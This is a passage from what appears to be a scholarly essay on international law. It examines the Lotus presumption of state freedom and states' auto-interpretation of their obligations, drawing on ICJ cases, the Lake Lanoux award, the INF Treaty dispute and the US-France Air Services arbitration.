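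In 2009 the ICJ decided a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over the San Juan River. A treaty of 1858 had given Nicaragua sovereignty over the river and Costa Rica a right of free navigation there for commerce. Nicaragua wanted the right read narrowly, to cover only trade in goods. The judges agreed that one should not presume limits on a state's sovereignty over its territory, but they did not accept that treaty terms imposing such limits must be read restrictively from the start. They interpreted the clause like any other and concluded that Costa Rican boats could also carry paying passengers, including tourists.

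In the case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, Nicaragua's duty corresponded to Costa Rica's right, so a reading that protected Nicaragua's sovereignty would have narrowed that right. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the usual rules of interpretation, a treaty's words are given their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The Convention has no rule favouring the state that made the promise.

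### When both states are free

A similar difficulty outside treaties is more damaging to the Lotus principle. Suppose one state wants to do something that would prevent another from doing something else, and no rule covers either act. A presumption of freedom favours both states, so it does not determine which must give way.

The *Fisheries* case of 1951 came close to this. Norway had drawn straight lines between points along its rugged coast and claimed exclusive fishing rights in the waters inside them and for four miles beyond. The United Kingdom objected because its trawlers fished in waters it regarded as high seas. Vöhringer counts the case as support for the presumption, since the ICJ asked whether any rule prohibited Norway's lines, not whether any rule authorised them. But a lawyer could just as well have asked whether any rule excluded the trawlers from those waters.

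The judges required more of Norway than the absence of a prohibition. They wrote that drawing boundaries at sea always has an international aspect and cannot depend on the will of the coastal state alone. They set criteria, such as whether the lines followed the general direction of the coast, and found that Norway's lines satisfied them. Judge Alejandro Álvarez went further in an individual opinion, arguing that the freedom to do anything not expressly forbidden had been a correct principle in the days of absolute sovereignty but no longer was.

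In the same year the ICJ decided a case in which it did leave two states with conflicting freedoms. Colombia was sheltering Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian political leader, in its embassy in Lima. The judges had already ruled that Colombia had granted him asylum improperly and that Peru did not have to let him leave the country safely. Peru now wanted Colombia to hand him over. The relevant treaty did not say whether Colombia had to, and the judges held that this silence did not oblige it to surrender him. They left the matter to convenience and "simple political expediency". Neither government had to give way, and Haya de la Torre remained in the embassy until they negotiated his departure in 1954.

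In 2015 the legal scholar An Hertogen, on whose work Vöhringer partly relies, argued that the Lotus principle is a misreading of the judgment. The majority had said that international rules serve two purposes, the coexistence of independent communities and the pursuit of common aims. A freedom to act unless an explicit rule forbids it does little for either. Hertogen defends the judgment itself and proposes that courts give weight to "locality" when states' claims of jurisdiction conflict.

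The text supports her reading, because the sentence about coexistence comes right before the one about restrictions. Locality would also help resolve many ordinary conflicts, where events are much more closely tied to one country than to another. It would probably not have decided *Lotus*, which had close ties to both countries.

Serdy sees nothing inherently wrong with two states having jurisdiction over the same events, provided that a state with a weak connection cannot displace the law of a state with a stronger one merely by acting quickly. The proviso matters because, if the only applicable principle is that each state is free to act, the advantage goes to whichever state acts first or can better resist the other.

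### How judges have used the principle

Scholars have read the ICJ's decisions in opposite ways. Hugh Handeyside argued in 2007 that the Court had never adopted the broad version of the principle and had regarded it from its early years as irrelevant at best and inaccurate at worst. Vöhringer finds the presumption throughout the same cases. He grants that the judges seem reluctant to use the name and suggests that they want to avoid association with the theory behind it. Csernus describes the ICJ's treatment of *Lotus* as a century of relative neglect.

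They disagree mainly about what counts as adopting a principle. Vöhringer's evidence is that the Court usually begins by looking for a prohibition. It does so in large part because a state that sues another has to allege that the other broke a rule. The judges look for that rule, and the claim fails if they cannot find it. A court could follow this procedure for decades without holding any view about what states may do in general.

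The *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986 contains the clearest statement in favour of the presumption. The United States, which had supported rebels against the Nicaraguan government, argued that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intentions. The ICJ considered it inappropriate to examine this allegation. It wrote that no rules limit a sovereign state's armaments except those the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this was true of all states.

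The presumption protected Nicaragua here. Because its armaments broke no rule, the United States could not treat them as a wrong that excused its own conduct. The passage also recognises only limits that the state concerned has accepted, which restores the requirement of consent that Vöhringer removes from the principle. But the judges were writing about armaments, which governments have long regulated by agreement, and they did not extend the point to everything a state might do.

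#### Nuclear weapons and the possibility of no answer

Ten years later the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Some governments objected to the word "permitted" because it seemed to imply that states need permission. The judges avoided the issue by observing that the nuclear-armed states taking part accepted, or did not dispute, that humanitarian law restricted their freedom, so the burden of proof made little difference to the case.

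The Court found no rule that specifically authorised nuclear weapons and no rule that banned them completely. It added that particular weapons are illegal because rules prohibit them, not because no rule authorises them, and supporters of the presumption often cite this remark. It then held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether their use would be lawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges divided seven to seven on this answer, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it. In his declaration, he described the 1927 approach as resolutely positivist and tied to the beginning of the twentieth century.

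Many lawyers read the Court's answer as a *non liquet*, a finding that the law is too unclear or incomplete to decide the question. If the Lotus principle applied to every gap in the law, a court would never need to make such a finding, because any gap would leave states free to act. Judge Gilbert Guillaume concluded that states do remain free to act where the law gives them no guidance. Handeyside, by contrast, concluded that the Court had declined to apply the principle.

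Vöhringer replies that there was no gap to fill, because the judges had already identified rules that generally prohibit the use of nuclear weapons and doubted only whether an exception existed. The presumption of freedom no longer applies once a prohibition is found. This reading removes the conflict with the Lotus principle but makes the Court's answer harder to explain, since one would expect a general prohibition to apply when nobody has established an exception.

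The judges also disagreed about whether they could give such an answer. Rosalyn Higgins, who dissented, objected that a *non liquet* had no place in the Court's case law. Vladlen Vereshchetin defended it for advisory proceedings, in which the Court describes the law and does not have to rule for one side. His distinction is sensible. A court hearing a dispute can always dismiss a claim for lack of a rule, which has the same practical effect as the Lotus presumption, but a court giving an advisory opinion can report that the law is unsettled.

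Mohamed Shahabuddeen's dissent raised the deeper objection that the judges of 1927 had not imagined that a single state might be able to destroy itself and every other state. He argued that a freedom derived from the coexistence of sovereign states could hardly include a freedom to end that coexistence. This is Hertogen's idea applied to the most extreme conflict between one state's freedom and another's.

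#### The Arrest Warrant opinions

In 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo over grave crimes allegedly committed in that country. Belgium relied on universal jurisdiction, the power to try certain crimes wherever they occur and whoever the victims are. In 2002 the ICJ ruled against Belgium because a serving foreign minister has immunity from foreign criminal courts. The court did not decide whether Belgium could claim universal jurisdiction, so only the separate opinions discuss *Lotus*.

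Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal wrote that the 1927 passage represented the high-water mark of laissez-faire in international relations, and that other tendencies had significantly overtaken that era. Serdy attributes the phrase "high-water mark" to the ICJ, but these three judges wrote it. They were less hostile to the presumption than the phrase suggests. They found no national court decisions that rested on universal jurisdiction alone, but added that this did not necessarily make such jurisdiction unlawful.

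President Guillaume thought that the UN Charter and decolonisation had strengthened the territorial limits on criminal law since 1927. Christine Van den Wyngaert, the judge appointed by Belgium, relied on *Lotus* in her dissent and found no rule against the Belgian legislation, though she saw some merit in the complaint that the *Lotus* test was too liberal.

Most writers now hold that a state needs a recognised basis, such as territory or nationality, to apply its law to conduct abroad. Vöhringer argues that this requirement only appears to contradict the Lotus principle, which began in this field. He points out that requiring authorisation is logically the same as prohibiting unauthorised conduct, so the modern law merely contains a broad prohibition that the judges of 1927 had not found.

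Vöhringer is right about the logic, but where state practice is thin, the choice of starting point can still decide who wins, as Nyholm's dissent in *Lotus* showed. Different areas of international law have settled on different starting points. States may not use force against each other unless an exception applies, and they may not send police into foreign territory without permission, but they may acquire any type of weapon that no rule prohibits. Vöhringer can describe all of this as a general freedom with some large prohibitions, but that description does not help decide which starting point governs a new subject.

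### The duty to prevent harm

A general duty can limit states' freedom to act much more than a specific ban, because it applies to activities that nobody thought to list. The leading example is the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ described it as a state's duty to use all available means to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment.

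No general rule forbids a state to emit greenhouse gases, and governments long treated the freedom to do so as part of their sovereignty. But in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (July 2025), the International Court of Justice concluded that the duty to prevent harm applies to climate change. Some states had argued that the duty covered only direct damage across a border, and that climate change was different because it is global and results from the combined emissions of many countries. The court rejected this argument, relying partly on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had described a general obligation to respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control.

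The International Court of Justice concluded that the wrongful act is a state's failure to meet its obligations to protect the climate, not the emissions themselves. A state may commit this act by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, or by failing to regulate private companies. Van Asselt and Rao, in *ICJ Advisory Opinion Fossil Fuel Feuds in The Hague*, note that fossil fuel production had received little attention in the international climate regime. Under the Court's reasoning, such inattention does not leave an activity free of rules, because the customary duty applies alongside the treaties.

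The duty begins when there is a risk of significant harm, judged by how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. The state must then act with due diligence, which includes adopting and enforcing suitable rules, gathering scientific information, assessing the effects of planned activities, and notifying and consulting other states where appropriate. It does not have to guarantee success, but it may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay. What diligence requires varies with a country's resources, though the judges called the standard for the climate "stringent".

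A state can breach the duty before any damage occurs. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, considers this an important clarification because some of the ICJ's earlier judgments had seemed to require actual harm. Anyone seeking compensation must still prove a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage, but a state that takes no measures proportionate to a known risk may already have to change its conduct. Every state also has a legal interest in this duty, so a state that has suffered no particular injury can invoke a breach.

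Jahn and Suchantke conclude in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* that states must now justify how they use a freedom they once took for granted. The opinion's passage on countries outside the climate treaties strongly supports this reading. Such a country may satisfy its customary duties by cooperating in a way equivalent to that of the treaty parties. If it does not cooperate in this way, it bears "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply. Under the Lotus presumption, the accusing state would have had to show that they did not comply.

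The opinion kept part of the older structure. Some participants wanted the International Court of Justice to address the consequences of harmful acts that international law does not prohibit. The court declined because the law of state responsibility attaches consequences only to wrongful acts. It also confined itself to existing obligations and repeated that a court cannot anticipate the law before legislators have made it. A state whose conduct breaks no rule still incurs no responsibility, so Vöhringer's version of the principle could survive the opinion, although it would apply to fewer activities.

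Someone who believes that only consent can bind states has more reason to object. Jahn and Suchantke observe that the judges extended the duty by deducing it from broader principles and a common interest in the climate, despite opposition from some governments. The opinion is also advisory, so its authority rests on the quality of its reasoning and on the judges' agreement. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* counts it as only the fifth of the ICJ's 29 advisory opinions to be unanimous, though judges who were not entirely satisfied added 12 separate opinions. Foster (2025) considers the opinion a diligent and reasoned account of the law.

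The duty's reach beyond the environment is less certain. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That rule is not limited to pollution, but it applies only where the conduct would infringe another state's rights. The detailed requirements of the climate opinion may not apply to every activity with dangerous effects abroad.

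Where the duty applies, what it requires depends on what is reasonable in a state's circumstances. A government that allows a polluting industry to expand can no longer argue convincingly that no rule covers the matter. It can argue that it has taken reasonable care, but it will usually have to judge for itself whether it has long before any court examines the facts.

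## How each state interprets its own obligations when no court can decide

A government that has to judge whether it has taken reasonable care is doing what lawyers call auto-interpretation. The term means a state's own reading of its rights and duties, and those of other states, where no body has authority to decide for both sides. Lawyers usually trace the term to Leo Gross, an Austrian-born scholar who taught in the United States, and his 1953 essay *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation*.

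Gross traced the problem to the lack of any institution with general authority to say what international law is, how it applies to a particular dispute or what sanction should follow. He argued that if the states in a dispute cannot agree on these points, each has a right to interpret the law for itself. Such an interpretation commits only the state that adopts it. Gross distinguished it from a decision, which would also bind the other side and which no state can make for another.

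### States as organs of international law

The essay appeared in a book on the theories of Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist, who described international law as a decentralised legal order. In a modern country, courts establish that someone has broken the law and officials impose the penalty. Kelsen thought that early legal orders left both tasks to the injured party, and that international law still did. A state that believes itself wronged establishes the breach and carries out the reprisal. He still regarded this as law because the rules authorise the injured state to act, and it then acts as an organ of the whole legal community.

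The French jurist Georges Scelle reached a similar view by looking at officials. He held that the same person can serve two legal orders, and called this *dédoublement fonctionnel*, or role splitting. A customs officer who lets a diplomatic bag through unopened is working for the national government. International law has no customs officers of its own, so the officer is also applying the international rule that protects the bag.

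Both theories explain how law can work without its own officials. But they treat a state that finds a breach as an organ of international law, which can make its finding look like a judge's ruling. The accused state is also an organ and may find the opposite, in which case one legal order would have produced two contradictory rulings on the same conduct. Gross's distinction avoids this problem because two interpretations can conflict without either being a ruling.

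Hernández explains in *Interpretative Authority and the International Judiciary* that Kelsen saw a legal text as a frame that allows several meanings, so whoever applies it has to choose one. In Kelsen's view, that choice creates law only if the law authorises the organ that makes it. He considered anyone else's reading as legally irrelevant as a private person's opinion about a defendant's guilt.

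Hernández thinks Kelsen was wrong about this last point. One of his counterexamples is Chile's claim to a zone extending 200 nautical miles out to sea, which had no authority behind it but led other governments to reconsider what custom allowed. Auto-interpretation can therefore matter beyond a single dispute, because a state that acts on its own reading of a customary rule adds a little to the practice that shapes the rule. Its reading does not bind other states, but they may adopt it.

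### Agreed readings and claims to finality

When all the parties to a treaty agree on what it means, lawyers call the result an authentic interpretation, though Kelsen uses "authentic" differently. *Authentic Interpretation in Public International Law* (2016) distinguishes this from auto-interpretation, in which one state interprets the treaty on its own. The parties together could rewrite the treaty, so there is little point in denying that they can also settle its meaning, but one party alone cannot do either.

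The United States and Russia reached such an agreed reading under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe how Russia wanted to put several warheads on a missile that the treaty limited to one. Russia declared the resulting missile a new type, although it was essentially identical to the old one and the treaty required new types to differ substantially. The United States chose not to object, and the treaty's joint commission agreed that inspectors would recognise the new missile by a red-painted box attached to the front of its container. Russia's declaration alone could not have made the missile compliant, but no dispute remained once both sides accepted the red box.

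Even an agreed reading may have less legal force than this suggests. Zarbiyev (2023), in *A Quiet Revolution in the Making*, points out that no instrument sets how much weight anyone's interpretation of a treaty carries. Lawyers often cite a 1923 opinion in which the Permanent Court said that only the body with power to change a rule can interpret it authoritatively. But the Court was discussing whether an intergovernmental conference could interpret its own earlier decision, not how parties interpret treaties. In 1966 the International Law Commission thought an agreement on interpretation must be read into the treaty, but by 2018 it had concluded that such agreements are "not necessarily legally binding". If that is right, two governments that share a reading may still have to show they meant to be bound by it.

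Auto-interpretation is also much weaker than a claim that a state's own view is final. Defendants at the Nuremberg trial of 1945 and 1946 made that stronger claim about Germany's invasion of Norway, arguing that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to act in self-defence and that its judgment was conclusive. A state under threat may have to make the first judgment about self-defence, but the judges answered that such claims must ultimately be open to investigation and adjudication if international law is ever to be enforced.

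### From binding law to self-application

The argument for auto-interpretation runs as follows:

1. International law binds states whether or not a court can enforce it.
2. Someone has to work out what a rule requires before a state can obey it or complain of a breach.
3. In the dispute at hand, no court or other body has authority to do this for both sides.
4. Each state must therefore do it for itself.

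The argument depends on there being law that a state can interpret correctly or incorrectly. A government that agreed with John Austin that international law is not law would have no legal obligations to interpret and would only need to consult its interests.

The premise about authority is most likely to fail in a particular case. It is true very often, because courts need the consent of both states. But two states that have accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over a treaty cannot rely on this premise when they disagree about that treaty. The premise can also be true when a state has to act but stop being true a few months later, as in the Pan Am dispute.

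Where all the premises hold for one state, they also hold for the other. A government may conclude that a treaty lets it build a dam and start building without its neighbour's agreement. The neighbour may conclude that the treaty forbids the dam, and may protest and refuse to help. Neither has to accept the other's view, because if the argument made the builder's reading binding on the neighbour, it would also make the neighbour's reading binding on the builder, and the dam would be both lawful and unlawful. The argument therefore supports a state's right to form a view and act on it, but not a right to have other states accept that view.

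### Lauterpacht's objection

Hersch Lauterpacht, a British scholar who later became an ICJ judge, argued in *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933) that a duty is not a legal duty if the party that owes it decides what it requires. By this reasoning, a borrower who promises to repay whatever he thinks he owes has promised nothing. In 1957 Lauterpacht applied similar reasoning to a self-judging clause in France's acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction.

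A defender of auto-interpretation can reply that it does not put a state in the borrower's position. The lender can read the contract too, and can keep demanding the money. What the borrower owes depends on the contract, not on his opinion of it, and the question stays open as long as the lender disagrees. Two states may settle such a dispute by negotiation, a court may later obtain jurisdiction, or a new government may admit that the old one was wrong.

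In Lauterpacht's defence, a question that stays open for decades is not much use to a lender. A borrower who already has the money loses little by continuing to disagree. The reply therefore shows that a legal duty can exist without a judge, but not that anyone can rely on it. The reply is also weaker when the state owed the duty cannot easily find out what the other state has done.

Hernández quotes Lauterpacht's warning that a judge can easily make an unsound decision look respectable by selecting a suitable rule of interpretation. A foreign ministry can do the same, and has a stronger motive. Even if a court reasons no better than the states in dispute, it has the advantage of being independent of both and able to bind them.

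### The Lake Lanoux award

In 1957 five arbitrators had to decide whether a state must stop what it is doing while another disputes its reading of a treaty. Lake Lanoux lies in the French Pyrenees, and its water runs naturally into the River Carol, which irrigates farmland in Spain. France planned to enlarge the lake's capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres and divert the water towards the River Ariège to generate electricity. France would return the same amount to the Carol through a tunnel before the river reached Spain. An 1866 agreement required notice of such works and protection for the interests of people across the border. Spain argued that France also needed Spanish consent.

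The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) says that each state must evaluate "in a reasonable manner and in good faith" the situations and rules that will involve it in controversies. If two states' evaluations conflict, they normally negotiate or turn to a third party, but neither has to suspend the exercise of its jurisdiction because of the dispute unless it has promised to. A state that goes ahead risks being responsible for a breach if it turns out to have exceeded its rights.

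The arbitrators thought that Spain's argument, pushed to the extreme, would mean either that any dispute would stop a state from acting or that states would have to submit every dispute to a third party. They found neither in international practice.

Under the award, a state's honest opinion is not decisive, because a government can be sincere and still fail the outside standard of reasonableness. In 1949 France had agreed to leave the lake as it was until the governments decided otherwise, while a joint commission of engineers studied the question. The two governments disagreed about what this promise meant, each relying on its own reading of the 1866 agreement. The Arbitral Tribunal accepted that both were acting in good faith, then made what it called an "objective search" for the promise's meaning. It concluded that the promise had lapsed with the commission, which had achieved nothing.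 This suggests that one honest reading can be better than another even before anyone chooses between them.

The arbitrators were stricter about whether France's duties under the 1866 agreement had arisen. France had said that its project could not harm Spanish water users and, at one stage, that the agreement's procedures therefore did not apply. The arbitrators held that the state planning the works could not be the only one to decide whether they might affect the river. France won because it had given notice and taken Spanish interests into account, not because it had declared the works harmless.

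Quotations from the ruling also tend to leave out its context. France and Spain had signed an arbitration treaty in 1929, and the arbitrators cited their own case as a perfect illustration of how the rules worked. A state could act on its own view because a third party could later correct it. The case also concerned works that France wanted to carry out on its own territory, whereas paragraph 81 of the 1978 Air Services award concerns a state that retaliates against another.

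### Whether the Lotus principle implies auto-interpretation

People often treat a state's freedom to act where no rule forbids it and its freedom to interpret the rules as two parts of the same sovereignty. One way to test this is to vary the two freedoms separately. The table compares a world where states may do whatever is not forbidden with one where they need permission, each with and without a court that every state must accept.

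| | Compulsory court | No compulsory court |
|---|---|---|
| Broad freedom: a state may act unless a rule forbids it | The court decides whether a prohibition exists. | Each state decides for itself whether a prohibition exists, and others may disagree. |
| Narrow freedom: a state may act only if a rule permits it | The court decides whether a permission exists. | Each state decides for itself whether it has permission, and others may disagree. |

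The Lotus principle applies where states have broad freedom to act, while auto-interpretation, in which each state interprets its own obligations, applies where no court has compulsory jurisdiction. Either condition can exist without the other, so neither idea implies the other.

International law has examples of the other combinations. *Nicaragua* combined broad freedom with a court that could decide its limits. The ICJ found that it had jurisdiction despite American objections, and then held that states may arm themselves as they like unless they have accepted a limit. Police operations abroad can combine a restrictive rule with the absence of a court. They need the other state's permission, but if the two states later disagree about whether it covered a particular arrest, and no court has jurisdiction, each will have to decide that for itself.

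The columns differ less in practice, since even states that have accepted a court's jurisdiction usually have to act before it rules. For those states, though, the court can end the disagreement.

The *Lake Lanoux* arbitrators treated whether a restriction exists separately from whether a state may act on its own view during a dispute. They said they would accept a restriction as serious as a Spanish veto only on "clear and convincing evidence", which resembles the refusal in *Lotus* to presume restrictions. In a later passage, on evaluating rules in good faith, they answered a different argument, that France had to wait while the dispute lasted. They could have required less evidence for a restriction and still allowed France to proceed on its own view.

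The Lotus presumption against restrictions on states and the Air Services principle that each state judges its own legal obligations reinforce each other when no court is available. A state that wants to act can declare that the evidence of a prohibition is insufficient and apply the presumption in its own favour. The other state can answer that a clear rule prohibits the act, so the presumption gives the first state an argument but does not settle the dispute.

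### The INF dispute

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 tested auto-interpretation where the stakes were high and much of the evidence was secret. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Under the treaty, the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles.

Like the other nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, the INF Treaty gave no one the power to rule on a breach. According to Podvig and Woolf, each side gathered data about the other and decided for itself whether the other was complying. The two sides could discuss problems in a Special Verification Commission. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the right to on-site inspections expired in May 2001, leaving satellites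 and other intelligence as the means of checking compliance.

#### The Russian missile

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the ban with a new cruise missile. It gave no details of the weapon, and Russia replied that the accusation came without evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) gives the fullest account of what followed. The State Department maintained that it had given Russia plenty of information in private, and by 2018 it listed the coordinates of tests and the names of the companies involved. But no American official publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 until November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*.

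A year later, Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, made the nature of the alleged violation public in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement from his office. He said Russia had first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then fired it from a mobile launcher on land, but to less than 500 kilometres. Neither test looked like a breach by itself, but Coats said that together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

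Coats complained that Russia had acknowledged the missile only after the United States named it, and had never answered questions about the fixed-launcher flights. Russia now said the 9M729 could not fly far enough to break the treaty. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign military attachés and the press. Officials said the missile was 53 centimetres longer than an older model because it had a bigger warhead and a different guidance system, and that its range was 480 kilometres, ten less than the older model's. A Russian general added that all surface-to-surface missile tests at the site between 2008 and 2014, except those of intercontinental missiles, had stayed below the treaty limit.

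Podvig, in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), called this a very strong statement because it seemed to contradict the American account directly. He wanted the United States to say exactly where it was false. The general might have left out naval missiles, whose tests were missing from the table Russia displayed. But the United States claimed that Russia had tested the 9M729 itself, not a naval missile that resembled it.

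The dispute depended largely on whether the missile that flew from the fixed launcher was the same as the one on the mobile launcher. Podvig and Woolf think that, by all indications, the United States had convincing evidence that the two were the same. It shared this evidence with some of its NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general described a violation as the most plausible assessment, and by December the allies had fully endorsed the American finding. Their endorsement makes the accusation more credible, though Russia had no reason to treat its rival's allies as impartial. The treaty had not created a tribunal, which might have examined the evidence in confidence.

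#### The Russian counter-accusations

Russia made three accusations of its own, one of them about target missiles that the United States used to test its missile defences. Some of these targets were built from parts of old long-range missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. The United States answered that the treaty expressly allowed old rocket stages for research, and that the targets had never carried weapons.

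Russia also argued that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. American officials replied that a missile destroys itself on its target, while a drone returns and can be reused. Both governments knew what a drone did, so they were disagreeing about the meaning of the treaty's words. The drafters probably did not have such aircraft in mind in 1987, but the Russian reading fits the quoted definition better than American officials acknowledged.

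The most serious complaint was about the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania. On warships, the same kind of launcher can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, whose range the treaty banned on land. The United States said that the version in Romania lacked the necessary software and equipment. It also argued that the treaty covered only launchers of *ground-launched* cruise missiles, and that nobody had ever fired one from an Mk-41. The Congressional Research Service considered these definitions somewhat circular, because a missile counts as ground-launched once someone launches it from the ground. It largely accepted the American reading, but thought that convincing Russia might be difficult, since the treaty did not require the two versions to look different.

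Each government also cleared itself. The Pentagon reviewed its own programmes and found no violation, just as Russia had investigated the American complaint and declared the case closed. The American finding against Russia was itself partly a policy judgement. Coats noted that intelligence agencies analyse the evidence, but policy officials from across the government decide whether it amounts to a breach.

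#### Why talks failed

The two governments had settled a comparable dispute before. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A 1972 treaty required early-warning radars to be on the periphery of a country and face outwards. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and suggested a definition of "periphery" that would include the site. In 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar.

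Podvig and Woolf attribute this partly to politics, because Moscow wanted further arms-control agreements and Washington had made clear that the radar was an obstacle. But both sides also understood the complaint. Anyone could see where the radar stood and which way it faced, and members of Congress visited it in 1987, whereas nobody could determine the 9M729's range by looking at it. The radar case is the best evidence for the reply to Lauterpacht, since the United States kept the question open by objecting for six years, until a Soviet government conceded the point.

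The United States and Russia also made little use of the forum they had. The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016, for the first time since 2000, and again in December 2017, but resolved nothing. At a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to show that the 9M729 could not reach the forbidden range if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused, saying that an inspection could not confirm the missile's range, and insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. The technical objection was reasonable, but the American position meant that Russia could satisfy the United States only by accepting its conclusion about the missile.

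By then President Trump had announced, in October 2018, that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and noted that China, which was not a party, was building such missiles. In December the United States declared Russia in "material breach" and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own participation the same day.

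Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, so the United States could leave without proving a breach to anyone. When the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, each government still maintained that it had complied and the other had not. On 22 August the State Department released more background on the alleged violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*.

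## The Air Services arbitration between the United States and France

The INF dispute ended without a ruling on which government was right. The dispute over Pan Am's flights to Paris also began with two governments acting on opposite readings of one agreement, but three arbitrators ruled on it about seven months later. Question A was whether Pan Am had the right to change aircraft in London, and Question B was whether the United States had the right to retaliate against French airlines before anyone had settled Question A.

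Damrosch (1980), in *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?*, wrote that the Air Services case "began as a very small dispute". She had been one of the State Department lawyers on the case, so her account is well informed but comes from one side.

### From a change of aircraft to a flight ban

The official text of the award, the United Nations' *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), sets out the events almost day by day. In 1960 the two governments added two routes to the 1946 agreement. American airlines could fly from the US west coast to Paris via London, and French airlines could fly to Los Angeles via Montreal. Neither country's airlines could sell seats for the short leg alone, so Pan Am could not pick up passengers in London and take them to Paris.

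Pan Am used the London route on and off until March 1975. In October 1977 it asked to reorganise its services so that several flights would be combined in London. France refused, and the arbitrators noted that the two aviation authorities did not then hold the consultations that would normally have followed under the agreement. On 20 February 1978 Pan Am filed a narrower plan for six flights a week in each direction, starting on 1 May. Passengers would cross the Atlantic in a Boeing 747 and continue from London in a smaller Boeing 727. Pan Am cited a temporary problem, Boeing's late delivery of new aircraft.

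The French civil aviation authority rejected the plan on 14 March. It reasoned that the agreement provided for changes to an aircraft of a different size only in France and the United States, and that a change in London therefore violated it. The US embassy asked France to reconsider, without success, and Pan Am started the service anyway. French police wrote reports on the flights of 1 and 2 May, but on 3 May they surrounded the aircraft at Orly and sent it back. Pan Am then suspended the service.

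The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration, on the understanding that Pan Am could keep flying until the arbitrators ruled. On 9 May, before France had answered, the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, ordered the French airlines Air France and UTA to file all their schedules for flights to and from the United States. This was the first step of a retaliation procedure in Part 213 of the Board's regulations. According to Damrosch, the Board could take that step against a treaty partner's airlines only after finding that the partner had impaired American rights or failed to prevent unfair treatment of American airlines. The Board found that France had denied rights under the agreement.

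France accepted arbitration in principle on 13 May but protested against the order. It warned that further unilateral measures would create "an additional dispute regarding legality and compensation". The French airlines tried and failed to have the order suspended, and filed their schedules on 30 May. A day later the Board issued a much harsher order. From 12 July, Air France would have to stop its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles via Montreal for as long as France kept Pan Am from changing aircraft in London. The Board had picked the route that France received in the 1960 exchange.

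Lawyers for the two governments met three times and signed their arbitration agreement on 11 July, one day before the deadline. The agreement required the Board to cancel its orders immediately and allowed Pan Am to make 95 flights each way between London and Paris, with the change of aircraft, before 10 December. Damrosch says this allowed the service on exactly half the days between the start of the dispute and the date set for the ruling, so that neither government's reading prevailed in the meantime. She adds that Pan Am did not benefit from the arrangement in practice.

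Until then, each government had acted on its own interpretation. A French regulator had decided that the agreement forbade Pan Am's service, and an American regulator had decided that it allowed the service and that France was in breach. Neither decision bound the other country. Pan Am had also acted on its own interpretation when it landed in Paris after France had refused permission. The arbitrators counted its landings, the police action and the American orders together as an "escalation".

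France complained that the United States had kept its orders in place to extract concessions. Damrosch lists four of them:

- France went to arbitration before Pan Am had finished its case in the French courts.
- It accepted a binding answer on the change of aircraft but only an advisory one on the retaliation.
- It accepted a hurried timetable.
- It let Pan Am operate part of the service in the meantime.

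The United States replied that none of these was a real concession. France had never asked for a binding answer on the retaliation, for example. The reply is fairly persuasive about the terms, but the signing on the eve of the ban suggests that the threat at least made France settle sooner. In 1979 Congress wrote a version of the Part 213 procedure into statute, and a Senate committee reported that a retaliatory power "can and does act as a persuasive deterrent".

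### Whether Pan Am could change aircraft in London

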